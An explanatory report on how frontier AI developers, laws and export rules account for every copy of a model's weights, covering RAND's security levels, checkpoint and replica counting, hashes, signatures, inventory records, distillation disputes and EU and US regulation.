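# Tracking Who Holds Copies of Frontier AI Model Weights

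## Why it matters who holds a copy of the weights

Tracking an AI model's weights means recording every copy and who is responsible for it. A model such as Claude or GPT is a set of computer files. The company that trained it normally runs those files on machines it controls and gives customers access over the internet. This record matters because anyone else who obtained the files and had suitable hardware could run the model without the company's help or knowledge.

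A present-day AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of arithmetic, and weights, which are the learned numbers that the arithmetic uses. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. This is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both models are old now, but the gap remains, and whoever takes the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, a thief would then need only computing power and the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

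A copy is any stored or loaded set of weights from which someone can run the model, including compressed versions and fine-tuned ones, which have had further training after the main run. Developers make many copies. RAND named five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public service through an API (which lets customers' software send requests to the model), and "on-premises" use, where another organisation runs the model itself. Each setting requires weights on some machine, and a popular service keeps many sets loaded at once. Developers also store backups and checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training.

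A developer cannot recall a copy of the weights that someone else holds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who finds a hazard in a model that it alone serves can patch or withdraw the model, whereas weights that someone else has downloaded keep working as before. An outside holder can also easily remove the safeguards. Some, such as filters that screen requests, are separate programs that the holder can leave off. Others, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights themselves, and fine-tuning can remove them. Users have already produced thousands of openly available text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could do the same to a stolen frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time) and then redistribute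 it at scale. The developer would not see how those copies were used, because its monitoring covers only the requests that pass through its own service.

Large models are a partial exception. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, notes that a model's size affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests work, because large models tend to run in commercial data centres. A cooperative data centre can stop a user from running a model, though the user may still have the file.

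There is little public evidence of outright theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably two (Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral). The two findings are compatible because in both leaks the developer had already given copies to outsiders. That is a reason to ask who holds the weights as well as how well they are protected.

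### Possession and access

A developer has less control over a company that holds a copy of a model's weights than over one that only uses the model through an API. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company, except to its partner Microsoft, and that third parties used its most capable models through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. If a bank had built a customer-service tool on GPT-4 at that time, OpenAI could have cut off its use of the model by closing its account. If OpenAI had ended its arrangement with Microsoft, the files would have stayed on Microsoft's disks until somebody there deleted them, and OpenAI would have needed a way to find out whether that had happened.

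Microsoft was in this case a holder, meaning the person or organisation whose machines or storage media contain a copy, whether or not they own the model. Holders of frontier weights fall into four groups:

- The developer's own staff work with weights daily, and a researcher who saves a set to a separate server has made one more copy for somebody to account for.
- Cloud companies hold weights because developers run models in data centres that belong to others, and governments hold them when they run a model on their own closed networks.
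- Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, may receive the files so that they can examine or retrain a model directly.
- Licensed customers pay to run a model on their own hardware.

Not all of these people need a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes controlled environments in which researchers can experiment with a model without direct access to the raw weights, and RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require the freedom to read all of them. Letting people use the model without giving them a copy is often the simplest way to keep the list of holders short.

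### What an inventory is for

An inventory is the developer's list of every copy, where it is and who is responsible for it. The chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a particular copy, from its creation to its deletion. A developer with only an inventory would know where its copies are now, but not who held them before.

The most ordinary use of an inventory is to limit the number of copies. A team that has to name an owner and a purpose for each copy will probably find some that have neither, and can delete them. After a leak, investigators can use the inventory to start with the people and machines that had the leaked version at the time, a much shorter list than everyone who ever worked on the model. Some laws and official codes also require developers to account for aspects of how they protect weights. A developer that wants to cut off a holder, such as a customer whose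 licence has lapsed or a contractor that has had a break-in, must know which copies that holder received before it can demand their deletion.

An inventory of files can't reveal a theft the way a stock list of physical goods can, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A count of the recorded copies will still match the inventory the day after the theft, so finding the extra copy takes other methods. Frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Size doesn't help protect an architecture, which an engineer can remember.

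### RAND's argument

The case for counting copies comes largely from the RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. The report is about theft and discusses record-keeping only as a defence against it. It lists 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, based on written sources and interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

One of the 38 attack vectors is to look for a less protected copy of the weights instead of attacking the well-guarded one. This may be a backup, a set of checkpoints that nobody deleted after training, or a temporary copy that a researcher made and forgot. The security team may not know that it exists. RAND's examples come from outside AI. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from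 backups in a less secure part of its systems. A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with details of the airport's security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Stronger protection for the main copy would not have helped in any of these cases.

RAND's general point was that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere: if a less secure copy exists, an attacker can still steal the weights, however comprehensive the rest of the security. A little arithmetic brings out how far the worst copy dominates. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ stand for each copy's chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing the model is

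1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

which can never be smaller than the largest *p*. Suppose a developer has nine copies with a risk of 0.1 per cent each and a tenth, on a forgotten server, with a risk of 20 per cent. The total comes to about 21 per cent. Perfect protection for the nine good copies would bring it down only to 20. Finding the tenth and deleting it would bring it below 1 per cent. The figures are invented, and real risks are not independent, since one intruder may reach several copies at once. But correlation does not rescue the developer from its weakest copy.

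A developer can log who accesses the weights, cap the rate at which data leave a machine, or confine staff to narrow software interfaces, but only on machines it knows about. This is why RAND said that many other forms of security require first bringing all copies onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems.

RAND sorted its recommendations into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system could be expected to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. A system at SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. A system at SL5 should withstand most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024, RAND judged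 that SL5 could not yet be achieved.

RAND's rule about copies starts at SL2, which accepts that researchers might make copies nobody tracks, so long as the developer either blocks copies that break the security rules or regularly searches its network for them. SL3 requires the weights to be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. These requirements rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed a good deal about the upper levels. Some insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Their views largely converged on SL1 and SL2, so the basic requirement to keep copies under control is among the less disputed parts of the framework.

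Others have since built on RAND's recommendations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promised to adopt measures based on them, but only if its models showed certain dangerous abilities. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which develops the top security level in detail, confines weights to isolated networks called enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave, and large transfers out of it must travel on encrypted physical media. Under that design, someone would normally have to carry a full set of weights to a new site, which should make copies far easier to count.

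*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to agreements between states. An inspector who wants to monitor how a model is used must cover every machine that runs it, and keeping the weights in a few known data centres is one promising way to make that possible. But the other party must then be able to verify that those sites are secure, including against the people who work there.

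### Published and unreleased models

Tracking copies is useless once a developer has published a model's weights. RAND left published models out of its report for a similar reason, that securing particular copies has no value once a model is publicly available. Licence terms do little to restore control. Meta's terms prohibited military uses of its open models, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that such use took place anyway. The paper also proposes letting only credentialed researchers download the weights of models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. The developer would then have a list of holders to maintain again.

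The copies that matter most are therefore of models that outsiders cannot download, and the strongest of these models are not available to the public at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that draws on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would restrict access, but the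 weights would still exist on every machine where the companies stored or ran them.

The defences around these models are weaker than RAND's framework recommends against a hostile state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". A company can miss that level by failing any of dozens of requirements, so the rating isn't evidence that either company has lost track of its copies. But it suggests that a capable state could reach some of them, and each additional copy gives its hackers another target.

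## What counts as a copy and what each record must contain

The number of copies a developer has depends on what counts as a copy. One trained model can exist as hundreds of snapshots from training, a few compressed versions and thousands of sets of weights loaded on servers, many of them split into pieces. Most of these clearly count as copies, because someone could run the model from them. The difficult cases are fragments and copies that exist for only a few minutes.

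### The forms a model takes

Developers save checkpoints because large training runs fail often. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected failures of processors or machines. The team behind Ling-1T, a model with one trillion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). They based the interval on the formula

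s = √(2880*C*/*F*),

where *s* is the interval in minutes, *C* is the time in minutes that each save costs and *F* is the number of failures per day. A cluster that fails four times as often should therefore save twice as often, which produces twice as many copies.

A training checkpoint counts as a copy because anyone who has it can discard the extra data and run the model. Weights at 16 bits take 2 bytes per parameter, but Han and colleagues put a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter, because it also includes a more precise version of the weights and running statistics that the training algorithm needs. A developer could reasonably leave out checkpoints from the first days of training, which are too weak to be worth much.

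The release version (the finished model) and its backups clearly count as copies. So do quantised versions, which store each number with fewer bits. Quantisation usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but the model still runs, and its smaller size makes it easier to steal. A fully fine-tuned model also counts, because it is a complete set of weights.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. It does not count as a copy because it is useless without that model, but the inventory should still list it beside its base. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues for verifying both parts and keeping a cryptographic link between them. If someone merges the adapter into the base, the result is a new complete set of weights and needs its own entry.

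Update files are a less familiar kind of fragment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to the results. Developers often run the attempts and the adjustments on separate groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model, and must send the new weights to the machines running the attempts after every step. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six serving engines each time. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the stored values changed per step in six open models, so its system sends only the changes. It also cites a report of updates averaging 1.98 per cent of a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or about 20 GiB. An update file cannot run by itself, but anyone with the previous version can use it to reconstruct the new version exactly, so developers should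 guard it like a copy. A thief who already has an older version may not need to move terabytes to steal a frontier model.

Large models do not fit on one processor, so operators split them over several. *Orbax* (2026), which describes software for saving and loading models, treats a group of devices that together hold the complete model as one replica. An inventory can likewise count the whole group, not each piece, as one copy. The entry should name the machines that hold the pieces, since anyone who can read all the pieces has the model.

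A disk cache, which is a set of weights that a server keeps so that it can restart quickly, counts as a copy. Operators have a strong reason to keep one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested a 140 GB file and found that a server with a cache was ready in 11.7 seconds, while one that had to download the file again took 40.7 minutes. Even without a cache, each new replica wrote a full temporary copy to disk when it started. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes how some cloud systems also put a shared cache between storage and servers, so a complete copy may be on a machine that never runs the model.

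Weights in processor memory also count as copies. They disappear when the power goes off, but someone who controls the machine could copy them while it runs. The number of these copies changes constantly because a service loads the weights again when it starts, when demand rises and when a machine fails (*FlashBoot*, 2026).

### A hypothetical count

A hypothetical developer has a model with one trillion parameters. The weights take about 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. During 80 days of training, the developer saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, or 2,400 in total, and kept every sixth one, or 400. It stores the release version at all three sizes, with one backup of each. It serves the 8-bit version from 5,000 replicas in ten clusters. Each replica is split over eight processors and has its own disk cache. Each set of weights on disk consists of 100 files.

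| Counting rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled locations | main store + backup store + 10 clusters | 12 |
| Distinct versions | 400 checkpoints + 3 release sizes | 403 |
| Each version in each location | 403 in main store + 3 backups + 10 clusters | 416 |
| Complete sets on disk | 400 + 3 + 3 + 5,000 caches | 5,406 |
| Complete sets on disk or in memory | 5,406 + 5,000 replicas | 10,406 |
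| Separate files and pieces in memory | 5,406 × 100 + 5,000 × 8 | 580,600 |

All of these totals are correct, and the largest is about 48,000 times the smallest. Measuring storage instead would not resolve the difference, because storage volume does not track the number of copies. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoints take up 5,600 TB, more than all the disk caches combined, though there are far fewer checkpoints. Serving the model at 4 bits would halve the volume on the servers but leave the number of copies unchanged.

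The totals also differ in how often they change. If the developer shuts down 2,000 replicas every night and restarts them by morning, the count of complete sets falls from 10,406 to 8,406 and back, while the number of locations stays at 12. Reconciling the count of complete sets, which means comparing the inventory with a fresh count and explaining every difference, would then turn up thousands of innocent differences a day, and one stolen copy would be hard to spot among them.

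The most practical approach is to make one entry for each version in each controlled location, which gives this developer 416 entries. A controlled location is a set of machines with one access list, monitored exits and a named person in charge. Software inside it may create and delete copies up to a stated limit, and a new entry is necessary only when weights go somewhere else. This fits RAND's advice to keep weights in a small number of centrally managed places. A thief needs only one complete copy, so adding a replica to a cluster of 500 hardly increases the risk, whereas adding a thirteenth location brings new staff and new network connections.

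This method's weakness is that it relies on monitoring the exits from each location. If an employee copies the weights to another disk in the same cluster, the inventory doesn't change, and the developer will notice only if the disk or its contents leave through a monitored route. Closing a location also requires a list of every disk in it, so the machines' logs must record the disk-level detail that the inventory omits.

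### Hashes and lineage

Each entry must identify a version, preferably by a cryptographic hash, which is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. A file name is less reliable because anyone can change it. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice two different files never share one. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB file while it downloaded added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53 per cent.

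This sensitivity is a problem when the same weights are packaged differently. Splitting a model into 16 files instead of eight produces a new set of hashes, even if the weights are unchanged. One remedy is to hash each tensor, or block of weights, instead of each file. Liu and Tsai (2026) had to do this in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* because a common compression tool can write a local file path into its output, which changes the hash of the whole file.

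Quantisation changes the numbers in a model's weights, so a compressed version's hash has no visible relation to its parent's. Linking the two requires a lineage record of what each version was made from and how. Liu and Tsai looked for such records in 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit. All of them lacked a full description of the software build that did the compressing. The build matters because two ordinary computers, given the same weights and the same program, produced different files in three of four compression formats, due to a compiler setting that affects rounding.

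A usable lineage record needs the hash of the source weights, the compression recipe for each tensor, the calibration data (statistics that guide the compression) and the build settings. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing recipes and settings for four repositories, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. They needed the original calibration file. When they recomputed the calibration data for one model from the same text, they got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

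A frontier developer that compresses its own model can record all this at the time. An inspector could then repeat the compression and confirm that a file descends from its stated parent, rather than take the developer's word for it. This method doesn't identify a compressed file found elsewhere without a record. For such a file, an investigator might look for a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights.

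### What a signature proves

*Caleta* (2026) points out that comparing hashes only helps if the expected hash comes from a trustworthy source. A replaced file will pass the check if the published hash was replaced too. Digital signatures address this. The signer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes this process for AI models.

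The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard format for such signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signer lists every file with its hash in a manifest, and one signature covers the whole list. A developer can sign with Sigstore, a free system that issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log is meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name unnoticed.

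A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the version is current. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker can substitute an older signed version, which will still pass verification. A signature on a compressed file also doesn't prove which model it came from, because a dishonest signer can sign any file. The biggest gap for an inventory is that a stolen copy has the same bytes as the original, so its signature is valid too. Sigstore's log records when someone signed a model, but not when someone later copies it.

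Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, go a little further. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any compressed version and each deployment. The deployment record would combine the hash of the weights with an attestation, a statement signed by a chip about a machine's hardware and the software it is running. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a register of the services authorised to run a model. Both are individual drafts, not standards, and both deal with models in use, so neither would reveal a forgotten backup.

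### The model record

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a "software bill of materials", or list of ingredients, should contain for AI. The 13 fields for each model include its identifier, version, producer, hash and lineage, all of which an inventory needs. None of the fields gives the location or holder of a copy, because the list describes only the model itself.

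A record for tracking copies has to add those fields. One of the hypothetical developer's 416 entries might look like this, with the evidence that could support each field.

| Field | Hypothetical entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version and parent | Release 3.1 at 8 bits, from release 3.1 at 16 bits, with both hashes | Repeating the hash and the compression |
| Form | Up to 600 replicas, each over eight processors, with disk caches | Machine logs and a fresh count |
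| Location | Serving cluster 7 | A visit, or attestation by the chips |
| Holder | The cloud company that owns the machines | Contract and ownership records |
| Responsible person | A named engineer at the developer, and a deputy | Their signed acceptance |
| Purpose | Public service through the API | Usage logs, in part |
| Authority | Security chief's approval, with its reference number | The signed approval |
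| Dates | Created 3 March, last counted 1 June, review due 1 September | Machine logs |
| Key identifier | The number of the encryption key that unlocks the weights | The key system's log |
| Deletion evidence | Blank until deletion | Storage logs and a signed statement |

Each record lists the holder and the responsible person separately because they often belong to different organisations. If a cloud company holding a copy has a break-in, the developer needs to know at once which of its own staff must act. The key identifier does not contain the key itself, so someone who steals the inventory cannot use it to decrypt anything.

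Most of the evidence comes from people and systems that the developer or the holder controls. The hash is the main exception, since anyone with the file can check it. Deletion is the hardest field to support, because a storage log can show that someone erased the recorded files but not that nobody copied them beforehand. The developer should therefore close an entry after deletion but keep it, so that investigators can see who had the weights if a copy surfaces years later.

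### Distillation makes no copy

Distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability without access to its weights. Someone sends the model a large number of requests, collects its answers and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights and often a different size and architecture, so it isn't a copy, and its hash won't match any in the inventory. A developer that distils its own model can record the relationship in the G7 group's lineage field, but a competitor that distils the model has no reason to record it.

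In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The exchanges went through the developers' APIs, cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of proxy services that concealed where the requests came from.

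China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The developers had made similar accusations before the advisory. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Lawfare. How much lasting ability the companies gained is also disputed. The agencies said that distillation significantly shortened the companies' development times, while the White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

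The agencies advised developers to watch for suspicious accounts and requests, subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and share what they learn with other companies. All three measures concern access to a model. A developer could have accounted for every copy of its weights throughout the alleged campaigns and found nothing unusual in its inventory.

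## What laws and official codes ask to be recorded

How useful a legal rule is for tracking copies depends on who must record what, who sees the record and who checks it. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring an inventory, but the developer keeps it. A 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the government who possessed their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The other laws and bills mostly concern theft, exports or testing before release, and none gives an outside authority a standing list of holders.

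### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models against theft. Developers can use a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with weights. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

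*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store a model's unreleased weights, so that every copy is accounted for. Weights count as unreleased even if the public can use the model through an API. The duty ends only when the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them. Signatories also agree to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and to check at least every six months which people and programs are allowed to access the weights.

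A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can stop tracking an ageing model once a more capable open one exists, even if the old weights have never left the developer's control. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little over the free model. Securely deleting the weights also ends the duty, but this is harder because a developer can delete only the copies it knows about.

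Read literally, the code requires a longer list than the 416 entries suggested earlier for the hypothetical developer, because each of that developer's 5,000 serving replicas has a disk cache on some device. The wording does not cover weights held only in memory. But a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A list with one entry per controlled location, backed by machine logs that identify the disks, would have a fair chance of being accepted.

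No regulator routinely receives the registry. Around the time of a model's release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes its security measures in general terms. It must also report any exfiltration of weights (their unauthorised removal from secure storage) within five days of becoming aware of it, though it may learn late, or never, that a file has been copied.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to request information, demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and issue fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The office may request any information necessary for assessing compliance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request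 Documentation and Information*. A signatory's registry would seem to qualify, so the AI Office could probably obtain it on request.

Requiring a registry does not ensure that anyone checks it against actual machines. The code calls for outside security reviews only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its first tool. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

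The Commission can also make the developer's own records less complete. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may demand access to a model's weights for an evaluation and appoint independent experts to conduct it. It may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track that access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This is reasonable, because a developer that can watch an evaluation could learn what the evaluators are looking for. But it would leave a gap in the developer's chain of custody while outsiders could access the weights. The regulation requires the experts to maintain security protocols, but the developer would have to trust that nobody had made a copy.

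### The American order on possession

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, went further than the EU code on who would see the record. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing large models with serious security implications. According to the Federal Register (2024), the reports had to cover "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures protecting them. A model's owner may not be the only one who has its weights. In 2023, for example, Microsoft also held weights that OpenAI owned. To report possession fully, a company would have had to name any outside holders, but the order did not require it to say how many copies existed or where they were.

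The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter's activities and plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the reporting criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports confirming that nothing had changed. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and check them by inspecting records and premises and taking sworn testimony.

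The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began. The 2024 survey appears to be the only time the US government ordered AI companies in general to report who possessed their weights. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company named who held its weights.

### The export rule on weights

Export controls produce a different record, of transfers to other countries. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips but also created a classification for model weights, 4E091. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

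*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer would have needed a licence or an exemption to send such weights to a foreign data centre, and US exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years. The government would have learned about licensed transfers abroad, but not about copies that stayed in the United States. It would have learned what a foreign recipient did with its copy only if officials carried out an end-use check.

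On 13 May 2025, the department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department had not taken the formal steps to rescind it, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the blanket decision not to enforce was also a rule, and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the export rule remained legally in effect, although the department had not changed its policy of not enforcing it.

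4E091 was therefore still law in mid-2026, but nobody was enforcing it. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep assessing their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. A developer that sends a large model's weights abroad has good reason to record the transfer, even if no official asks for a record.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had strong cybersecurity abilities and went to a restricted group of users, while Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for general use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 12 June that it needed a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic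 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The administration acted after hearing of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer.

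Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exports and transfers of either model no longer needed a licence.

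This case concerned access to the models far more than the weight files themselves. Anthropic's customers used the models by sending requests to a service, so the company could comply the same night by switching it off. It could not have switched off copies on customers' own machines. The directive also did not reduce the number of copies on the machines that had been serving the models.

The law on this point is unsettled. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department took two new positions. It treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item, and it treated remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard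 Law Review essay similarly argues that a user who receives an answer from Fable never receives the technology behind it.

The department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. In response, the essay compares distillation to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States that runnable version still does not count as an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the department withdrew it a week later.

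Employees who work directly with weights are in a different position from customers because, according to the essay, giving them access to the weights probably does release controlled technology. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A developer could therefore export a model by adding a foreign engineer to an access list, even if no file is moved.

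A rule of this kind requires a developer to list the people who can reach each copy as well as the organisation that holds it. The inventory entry for a serving cluster might name a cloud company as the holder, which is enough to show whose machines contain the copy. To establish whether a foreign national can reach it, the developer also needs the citizenship and residence status of everyone on the cluster's access list, including the cloud company's staff. If 40 different people have access at each of the hypothetical developer's 12 locations, the developer must keep 480 personal records and update them whenever somebody joins, leaves or becomes a permanent resident. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. The letter of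 26 June approved organisations together with their foreign staff, which partly restored the simpler list of holders.

### State laws and federal bills

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to list the copies of their model weights or who holds them. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They must report unauthorised access to weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the access results in death or injury. The theft of a complete model would not by itself meet that condition. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

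The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would remove California's condition about death or injury. It would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any modification or exfiltration of them, as a "critical safety incident". The developer would have to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Late reporting could cost up to $1 million a day.

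The bill would also require large developers to register. On the registration form, they would give their names, addresses, contacts and major owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent if the company is privately held. The form has no place for the cloud companies, evaluators or customers that hold copies of the weights. The department would publish a list of registered developers.

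The bill's provisions on outside checks are stronger. Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it was following its published safety framework, which must cover the protection of unpublished weights. The auditor would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Large developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment from a licensed organisation at least every six months. The bill doesn't mention inventories of copies, but the audits might produce them, because an auditor could hardly judge whether a developer was preventing unauthorised transfers without asking where the copies were.

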